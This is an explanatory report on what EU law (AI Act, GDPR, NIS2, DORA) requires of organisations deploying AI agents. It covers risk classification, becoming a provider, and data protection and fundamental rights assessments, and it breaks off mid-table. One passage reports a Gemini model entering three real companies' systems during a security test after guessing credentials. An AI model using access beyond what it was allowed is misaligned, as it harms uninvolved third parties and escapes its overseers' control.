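# What deployers of AI agents must document, assess and report under EU law

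## AI agents, their deployers and the EU laws that bind them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the rules concern companies that build AI, but a smaller set applies to deployers, the organisations that use AI in their work.

Many deployers now use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as email, databases or payment systems. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before agents were common, and neither the original text nor the amendments of July 2026 define them. The Act still applies to agents, as do EU laws on personal data, cybersecurity and finance.

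### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent acts without waiting for that decision. An agent told to pay this month's supplier invoices opens the mailbox, reads the attachments, looks up the purchase orders and sends instructions to the bank, and the result of each step shapes the next. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only once somebody relies on it, whereas the money may have left the account before anyone notices an agent's mistake.

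*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins its legal analysis with the example of an AI agent running a vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run one in an office, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its orders to demand, but finished the month at a loss. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. It then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

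Little money was involved. Gardhouse and colleagues find the failure legally interesting because it was spread over a month of actions rather than confined to a single output, such as a biased score or a false prediction. Some of the actions were competent and others absurd, and it would have been hard to predict which would be which.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and their mistakes can now have wider effects. In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be within the scope of the test. Although this happened in a developer's test, it affected people who had no part in the exercise, and the same can happen to a deployer.

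### Why the AI Act covers agents without defining them

The Act defines the "AI systems" it regulates broadly. Article 3(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a machine-based system that can work "with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". Those outputs include decisions as well as content, so the definition isn't limited to systems that produce text. An agent that pays an invoice, for example, changes a virtual environment.

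Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the seven elements that the Commission's guidelines draw from this definition, including autonomy, objectives and interaction with the environment. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they are a sensible starting point when a vendor claims that its product is "just automation".

The closest thing to an official position on AI agents is *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help desk for the Act. The Commission notes that people use the word "agent" inconsistently. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products. Because the agent usually also has some form of interface, the whole normally counts as an AI system. The existing definitions therefore cover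 agents without a separate category. The Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". A deployer can rely on the conclusion that the Act applies, but should expect the details to change.

Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems but doubt that the Act fits them well. They argue that it rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is clear who is responsible for what. All three assumptions are harder to maintain for an agent that picks up new tools and adapts over long sequences of actions.

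The term "Agentic AI" now appears in Annex XIV of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026 (hereafter the AI Omnibus), added this annex, which lists the codes that bodies certifying high-risk systems use to state what kinds of AI they are competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers systems based on emerging technologies that no other code fits, "including Agentic AI". The annex does not explain the term, and the code creates no duty for deployers. The code also has limited practical use, because among the sensitive uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently fall within these codes.

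### Model provider, system provider, deployer

Suppose an electricity supplier with 400 employees buys an agent to check and pay its invoices. A software company built the agent and sells it under its own brand. The language model inside comes from a third company.

The company behind the model is a provider of a general-purpose AI model and must keep certain documentation and pass information to those who build on the model. The software company is the provider of the AI system. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The electricity supplier is the deployer because it uses the system under its authority. It is the deployer even though the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the definition does not mention ownership or hosting. The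 definition excludes only personal, non-professional use. An employee who has an agent book a family holiday is therefore not a deployer, but a self-employed travel adviser who uses the same agent for clients is.

One organisation can hold more than one role. If the electricity supplier had built the agent itself and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer. A deployer that changes a purchased agent's purpose can also become a provider.

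The division matters because it does not match who knows what. The model company generally has the most technical expertise, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but it cannot foresee risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The electricity supplier knows that setting, including which mailbox the agent reads, what payment limit it has, and which suppliers change their bank details twice a year. It knows little about how the model behaves in difficult situations. Therefore only the deployer can assess some of the risks, and it has to get information from others to do so.

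The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people use their AI systems' output within the EU, as the law firm Cooley notes in its overview of the amendments.

### Three groups of duties

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and requires transparency from systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. It leaves other systems largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the Commission, when preparing its proposal, estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall in the largely unregulated group. The estimate predates the spread of agents. A few duties apply to every deployer whatever the system's risk, although the same page describes systems in this group as free of any requirements.

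**AI Act duties for every deployer.** Article 4 concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Until July 2026, deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Cooley describes the change as moving the emphasis to the Commission and the member states, which must support these efforts. But paragraph 1 of the published text still begins with what providers and deployers "shall" do, so deployers should continue to keep training records.

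Article 5 prohibits certain AI practices. For agents, the Commission singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Article 5 also bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer normally couldn't use an agent that coaches call-centre staff by detecting anger in their voices. Article 50 adds transparency duties that depend on what the system does. Most of these apply to providers, but deployers must disclose certain AI-generated or altered content.

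**The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems** are much heavier. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. A system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of a use in one of eight sensitive areas (Annex III), which include recruitment and access to essential services such as credit. Paying invoices is not a listed use. If the electricity supplier's personnel department has the same agent sort job applications, that use is listed, and the consequences take some care to work out.

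**Duties from other laws.** Three matter most for agents:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data in almost every organisation.
- NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, under national laws that implement it.
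- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, does similar work for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and also regulates how they manage their technology suppliers.

Whether the GDPR, NIS2 or DORA applies does not depend on the AI Act's risk levels. Under the amended Article 2(7), the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from limited provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, but using it brings GDPR duties from the first day because invoices and emails name people. The electricity supplier's NIS2 risk management also has to cover it. If a bank bought the agent, DORA would apply.

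### The timetable, and why it moved

Article 113 of the Act, as the AI Omnibus amended it, sets the dates. The first three have passed.

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for a deployer of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibited practices | Binding now, whatever the agent's risk level |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency under Article 50; enforcement begins | Binding now; deployers must disclose certain AI-generated content |
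| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; the end of extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content | Binding now; the ban covers deployers that use a system for that purpose, while marking is the provider's task |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Not yet binding; Articles 26 and 27 start here for most agents that are high-risk |
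| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I | Not yet binding; relevant to agents in products such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed the rules by sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems.

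In the recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons. The first is the lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Without one, the company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and the regulator may disagree. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. The second reason is that member states were late in setting up the authorities that are meant to apply the rules.

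Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time. Events so far lend this criticism some support on both causes of the delay. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management and is meant for providers of AI systems, not deployers. In August, EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) noted that effective enforcement still depended on member states properly designating and funding their authorities. The new deadlines are also fixed calendar dates, so if the standards are late again, the deadlines will change only if the legislature changes them.

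Besides delaying deadlines, the AI Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 and lets deployers reuse parts of their GDPR assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.

Article 111(2) also softens the December 2027 deadline. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before its deadline only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market, so a deployer that buys a later copy can benefit too. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because rebuilding a product around a new model could well count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This later date concerns systems already on the market, so a town hall that buys a newly launched high-risk agent in 2028 should not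 rely on it, although some summaries, including Cooley's, present it as a general extension for the public sector. The Commission's FAQ page still gives the old dates on this point.

There has been no further postponement since July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, still gave 2 December 2027 as the date for the fundamental rights assessment. It also reported that the Commission was collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

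The summer's agent incidents have not changed the law either. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Legal experts whom Soares interviewed were less sure, mainly because the Act applies to products that have been placed on the market or put into service, and the models involved were still in testing. That gap matters less to deployers, whose agents are already in use, but they are still waiting for official guidance specific to agents. On 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, discussed AI companions or AI agents as possible subjects for its future work.

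## Working out which duties apply to a given agent

The electricity supplier can use the same agent to pay invoices or to sort job applications, but sorting applications brings much heavier duties. A deployer therefore needs to know what its agent does, and whom it affects, before it can work out which rules apply.

For the uses listed in Annex III, Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, and Article 25, which can turn a deployer into a provider, do not apply until December 2027. But a deployer already needs many of the facts used to apply these articles in order to comply with current rules, such as the GDPR. A firm that signs a three-year contract for an agent in 2027 will also be using it when the high-risk rules start.

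### List what the agent does

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises providers to base their compliance work on a complete inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, which data it moves, which systems it is linked to and whom it affects. The paper puts this inventory ahead of any analysis of the agent's architecture because most agents share the same design, a language model that calls tools. Legally, agents differ in the field they work in, the kinds of action they take and whose rights those actions affect.

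This advice is for providers, but a deployer is often better placed to follow it. For the invoice agent, the external actions are reading the accounts mailbox, writing to suppliers and sending payment instructions. The data flows include names and bank details, which go to the vendor's servers and probably on to the company that runs the language model. The connected systems are the mailbox, the purchasing database and the bank's payment interface. The affected people are suppliers' staff, self-employed suppliers who depend on prompt payment, and any employees whose expense claims arrive in the same mailbox.

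Because an agent chooses its own steps, the inventory should cover everything its permissions allow, not only what the accounts department expects it to do. For example, if the invoice agent can open every shared mailbox, it can read the job applications sent to one of them.

Nannini and colleagues match common types of agent with the rules they trigger. A customer service agent falls under Article 50 of the AI Act because it interacts with people, and it may become high-risk if its output informs credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, if its code ends up in such a product. A sales agent that sorts potential customers triggers the GDPR's rules on profiling.

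### Test each use against Annex III

Annex III makes an agent high-risk only if the agent is put to one of the particular uses listed under the annex's eight areas. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it. In employment, the listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (point 4(a)), as well as making decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, and monitoring performance (point 4(b)). An agent that answers staff questions about holiday entitlement works in the same area but does none of these things.

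The test depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The table applies the test to tasks that an electricity supplier might give an agent.

| What the agent does | Listed in Annex III? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants on their CVs | Yes, point 4(a) | High-risk, with no exception available |
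| Files applications by vacancy and flags duplicates | Yes, point 4(a) | The provider can probably claim an exception if no part of the agent scores applicants |
| Summarises meetings and circulates action points | No | Not high-risk |
| Rates employees on what they said in those meetings | Yes, point 4(b) | High-risk |
| Checks and pays suppliers' invoices | No | Not high-risk |
| Judges the creditworthiness of households that want to pay in instalments | Yes, point 5(b) | High-risk |
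| Judges the creditworthiness of companies only | No, point 5(b) covers natural persons | Not high-risk |
| Disconnects part of the grid to prevent an accident | Yes, point 2 | High-risk, as a safety component |

The two meeting agents could use the same recordings and the same model. If a manager asks the first agent which team members contributed least, that single instruction moves it towards a listed use.

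The grid example depends on the definition of a safety function, which the AI Omnibus narrowed. A component now has one only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The European Union also excluded systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules meter readings is therefore outside point 2.

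According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system does not stop being high-risk because a person approves its output. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, which is the subject of Article 6(3).

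### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class even though its use appears in Annex III. The system must meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants read narrowly:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as converting scans into text or filing documents in fixed folders. Labelling documents as more or less useful goes too far, because it involves a value judgement.
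- **It improves the result of a finished human activity**, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report. A system that proposes a substantially different result is doing more than improving it.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
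- **It performs a preparatory task**, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that apply. A recommendation on an individual case is no longer preparatory.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or health. Ranking applicants by suitability is profiling, so an agent that ranks CVs remains high-risk however small its part in the final choice. Profiling the recruiters also rules out an exception. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics while doing so. Without that profiling, it might have met the third condition. Outside the uses in Annex III, profiling does not make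 a system high-risk, although the GDPR still applies.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. The Commission encourages deployers to look up the entry before they buy. The deployer of an exempt system has no high-risk duties either. If an authority later rejects the provider's reasoning, the deployer may face duties it has not prepared for.

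### Agents made of several parts, and agents sold for everything

Splitting a high-risk task between several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third drafts invitations to the ten best matches. Each step might pass as procedural or preparatory, but together they select candidates. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats such a combination as a single system and expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Truly separable functions can stay outside that system, such as an agent that books a room after a recruiter has chosen whom to interview.

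The draft is inconsistent on this point. Paragraph 75 requires the linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose, whereas paragraph 90 could mean that any system forming part of an agentic system loses the exception. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which deals with something else; the intended reference is probably paragraph 75. The narrower reading makes more sense, since the broader one would deny the exception to a duplicate checker merely because an agent calls it.

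People could use a general-purpose assistant for almost any purpose listed in Annex III. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether this makes tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT automatically high-risk. Its starting position is that the user determines the specific use, and so may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk.

The European Commission places more of the responsibility on the vendor. If the vendor presents its system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system is then high-risk from the start, and the vendor is its provider. This applies even if the terms of service exclude recruitment but the vendor's demonstrations show the system shortlisting candidates. A deployer should therefore keep copies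 of the sales material as well as the contract.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the privacy software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December there was no sign that it had adopted one. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point. A deployer that classifies an agent now should record that it relied on the draft and check the classification against the final text.

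### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things. The first is putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. The third is changing the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

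A change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The second is that the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

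*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

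Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on last year's applications, or change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off on the vendor's own settings page. Each could alter who gets an interview. Whether they count depends largely on how broad the vendor's initial assessment was, so a deployer should ask which settings and uses it covers before changing anything. Deployers of agents should pay particular attention to new tools, because Schnurr mentions added tools and greater autonomy among the changes that can affect compliance.

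Schnurr doesn't want routine updates to count as substantial changes, so that firms aren't afraid to improve their systems. The paper comes from a think tank project supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and that position suits them. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial one.

A change of purpose can be just as hard to identify. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose assistant has clearly changed the assistant's purpose. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives all its staff the same assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they have the assistant summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons. Nobody decided to turn the assistant into a recruitment system, and it is unclear whether the company has become a provider. An agent may also take up a high-risk task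 on its own while pursuing a broader goal. Article 25 presupposes that somebody changed the purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to such cases.

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they are published, the safest course is to list the permitted uses in writing and remove the agent's access to data it would need for any other use. Instructing staff is weaker protection because it does not restrict an agent that chooses its own steps.

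A deployer that becomes a provider takes on the duties in Article 16. It must:

- meet the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking;
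- put its name and contact address on the system or its documentation, and register itself and the system in the EU database;
- keep the documentation for ten years and retain the logs under its control;
- correct, disable or withdraw the system if it does not comply, and demonstrate compliance when an authority asks;
- meet EU accessibility requirements.

As a provider, the firm must also monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Because it is still using the system, it also has the deployer's duties under Article 26. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The AI Omnibus allows smaller firms to use a simplified documentation form. With 400 employees, the electricity supplier is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, but it may qualify as a "small mid-cap" if its turnover or balance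 sheet is low enough.

### When the original vendor owes no help

Much of this work requires knowledge that only the original vendor has. The vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Article 25(2) normally obliges it to cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended text, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing and validation.

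The vendor has no duty to help under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A firm that uses such an agent to rank applicants anyway has to document a model it did not train and show that it is accurate, with no right under that article to the vendor's files. It may also breach its licence. Vendors have good reason to include the exclusion, because applying it consistently lets them avoid both the high-risk classification and the duty to help.

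Schnurr points out that the Act does not settle what form the exclusion must take, or whether the vendor must back it up with technical restrictions. Article 25(4) separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and those who supply its components, including AI models, and it has no comparable exclusion. The new provider might therefore still be entitled to some cooperation under that paragraph, but no court has tested this argument, and a firm would be unwise to base a recruitment process on it.

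Even with the vendor's help, compliance may be impossible. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. Repurposing a general agent for a use in Annex III is a poor choice for most deployers. They would do better to buy a system whose vendor sells it for that use and accepts the provider's role, or to agree in writing on the vendor's assistance before repurposing an agent.

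### How long an older agent stays exempt

A high-risk agent that reaches the market before the December 2027 deadline is exempt under Article 111(2) until its design changes significantly. Under Recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the test is largely the same as the one in Article 25.

Part of that test is whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. This is hard to apply to a system sold before the deadline, which may never have had such an assessment. Without one, the vendor cannot show that it planned an update from the start. The test then depends on whether the update changes the system's purpose or affects how far the system meets the requirements. Schnurr also draws a rule of thumb from the Commission's general guide to product law, under which a change is substantial if it creates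 a new hazard or raises the level of risk beyond the original risk assessment.

Suppose a recruitment agent first went on sale in the EU in May 2027. In January 2028, the vendor repairs its connection to the calendar. This is maintenance, so the exemption still applies. In April, the vendor replaces the language model, and the agent now ranks many applicants differently. This probably ends the exemption. The vendor could argue that the design is unchanged because only a component is new, but the model does the ranking, and the Act regulates accuracy and bias, among other things. Even if the exemption survived this change, it would probably not survive an update in June that lets the agent reject applicants by itself.

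Vendors that build on language models often replace the models at least once a year, so an agent of this kind would probably stay exempt for months rather than years after the deadline. A deployer could try to keep the old version, but it would miss improvements, and model companies withdraw old models. The recitals of the AI Omnibus describe the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged". This is stricter than Article 111(2), which allows changes that are not significant.

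If the vendor significantly changes the system, the exemption ends even if the deployer has done nothing, and the deployer's duties under Articles 26 and 27 begin along with the vendor's. If the deployer makes the change, it may lose the exemption and become the provider at the same time. The exemption is unlikely to help a firm that first uses a general-purpose agent for recruitment in 2028, because the system on the market before the deadline was not high-risk. It never covers the practices prohibited by Article 5 and does not affect duties under the GDPR.

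### Put the decision in writing

The Act does not require a deployer to record how it classified an agent, but a deployer without a record will struggle to explain later why it treated the agent as low-risk. The European Commission sets out what a provider's assessment under Article 6(3) should contain: the intended purpose, why the use falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. A deployer can use the same structure and add facts about its own setting. The record should state the product, its version, the underlying model, the date and the person responsible, with a separate entry for each use.

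For the electricity supplier, whose vendor sells the agent for accounting and clearly excludes recruitment, two entries might look like this:

| What to record | Paying invoices | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's stated purpose | Covers this use; contract and sales material on file | Excludes this use consistently |
| Actions and permissions | Reads the accounts mailbox, writes to suppliers, sends payment instructions | Would read applications and produce a shortlist |
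| Data, systems and people | Bank details and names; purchasing database and bank; suppliers and staff | CVs; personnel database; applicants |
| Annex III | No listed use | Point 4(a) |
| Article 6(3) | Not needed | No exception, because ranking is profiling |
| Role under Article 25 | Deployer | Would become provider, with no right to help under Article 25(2) |
| Article 111(2) | Not relevant | No exemption to rely on if the use starts in 2028 |
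| Other laws | GDPR and NIS2 | GDPR and NIS2 |
| Decision | Approved | Refused; access to the applications mailbox removed |
| Reasons to review | New tool, new model, new department, final Commission guidelines | A new request, or a vendor that offers a recruitment version |

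## Assessing the effects on people before use

The electricity supplier's record lists the people whom its agent affects, but not what could happen to them. EU law provides two assessments of those possible effects. Article 35 GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from every organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from a much smaller group of deployers. A private company that buys an agent to rank job applicants will usually need a DPIA but not a FRIA.

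| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Binding from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |
| Who must do it | Any organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data | Public bodies, private bodies providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Trigger | Processing likely to result in a high risk to people | First use of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
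| Subject | Risks that arise from processing personal data | Risks to any fundamental right, whether or not they arise from personal data |
| Who receives it | Nobody automatically, but the data protection authority must see it if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, with one narrow exception |
| When to update it | At least when the risk changes | When the deployer considers that any required element has changed |

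### When an agent needs a DPIA

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the invoice agent, that is the electricity supplier. The vendor that handles the data on the supplier's behalf must assist. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) traces the duty to the end of an older system, in which organisations notified regulators of most processing in advance. Controllers now judge the risk themselves and must be able to show how they did it.

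Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA in three situations:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health or biometric data, or of criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

An agent that scores every job applicant normally carries out a systematic evaluation. This is true even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because Article 35(3) does not require decisions to be based solely on the automated evaluation.

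In other cases the controller has to judge whether a DPIA is needed. EU data protection regulators adopted nine criteria for this in 2017: scoring, automated decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people, innovative technology, and processing that keeps people from a right or a service. Processing that meets two of them usually needs a DPIA, and sometimes meeting one is enough. Each national authority also publishes a list of processing for which it always expects a DPIA.

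The invoice agent is a less clear-cut case than the recruitment agent. It already meets two criteria, because it uses innovative technology and the expense claims in its mailbox concern employees, whom the regulators count as vulnerable. The supplier could argue that no DPIA is needed because the claims are incidental and nobody faces a serious consequence. But it would have to write that argument down, and a short DPIA takes little more work.

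### What the DPIA must contain

Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and "where appropriate" the views of the people concerned or their representatives. For a recruitment agent, those representatives could be the works council.

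The description is the hardest part to get right for an agent. In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 comment for a privacy professionals' association, Kumar observes that compliance teams can usually name the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less certain what the system can reach once somebody connects it to email, personnel files or legal documents. Kumar argues that these permissions often matter more than the model's architecture. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is a good reason to base the description on the inventory of the agent's permissions. The controller should reopen the DPIA when the agent gets a new tool or data source.

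If the DPIA shows that a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. A deployer that expects to need this consultation should leave at least fourteen weeks for it before the planned launch.

There is no compulsory form yet, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, is trying to establish a common one. Its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a draft template on 14 April, and the consultation closed on 9 June. Once the template is final, national authorities will either adopt it as their only one or make their own compatible with it. There was no sign of a final version by early December, but the EDPB (2026) encouraged organisations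 to use the draft in the meantime. The law firm Reed Smith, in *One template to rule them all*, welcomes the initiative but would like a clearer order or an explicit link between each risk and the measure that reduces it. Deployers can easily add that link themselves.

From December 2027, Article 26(9) of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to use the information that the provider gives them under Article 13, mainly the instructions for use, when they carry out a DPIA. This applies to the private employer with a recruitment agent as well, even though it doesn't have to write a FRIA. An employer that buys such an agent before then should ask for the same information in the contract.

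### Who must carry out a FRIA

Article 27(1), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page reproduces, binds the following deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, such as ministries, municipalities and public universities;
- private entities that provide public services;
- anyone who uses a system listed in point 5(b) of Annex III to assess people's creditworthiness, other than to detect financial fraud;
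- anyone who uses a system listed in point 5(c) to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. A town hall that has an agent rank job applicants therefore needs a FRIA, while a furniture factory using the same agent does not. For credit and insurance, the duty depends on what the system does rather than who deploys it, so an online shop that has an agent decide which customers may pay later may also need one.

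Whether the electricity supplier needs a FRIA depends on how it uses the agent. It needs one if the agent judges whether households may pay in instalments, because that is a credit assessment, but not if the agent disconnects part of the grid, because Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure. The answer is less clear for a recruitment agent, because it depends on whether supplying electricity is a "public service". Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. Energy is missing, but the list is open, and households depend on electricity at least as much as on some of the services named. The supplier can reasonably consider itself an ordinary private employer, though it should record why.

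### What the FRIA must contain

Suppose a city's housing benefit office plans to introduce an agent in March 2028. The agent reads applications, checks incomes against the tax and employment registers, asks applicants for missing documents and proposes a decision, but a caseworker makes the final one. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers evaluating who is eligible for public benefits, and the city is a public body. The city therefore needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) with the six elements of Article 27(1).

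| Required element | What the benefits office might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | The steps from application to decision, the registers that the agent can query, the messages it can send, and the point at which a caseworker takes over |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day from March 2028, for about 900 applications a month |
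| (c) The categories of people likely to be affected | Applicants, their partners and children, and landlords; in particular people with irregular incomes, disabilities or foreign documents |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | Wrong refusals where income varies from month to month, a weakness that the provider discloses |
| (e) How human oversight will work, according to the instructions for use | Which caseworkers review proposals, what they see, and how they override the agent |
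| (f) What happens if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who can suspend the agent, how the office repays missed benefits, and where applicants can complain |

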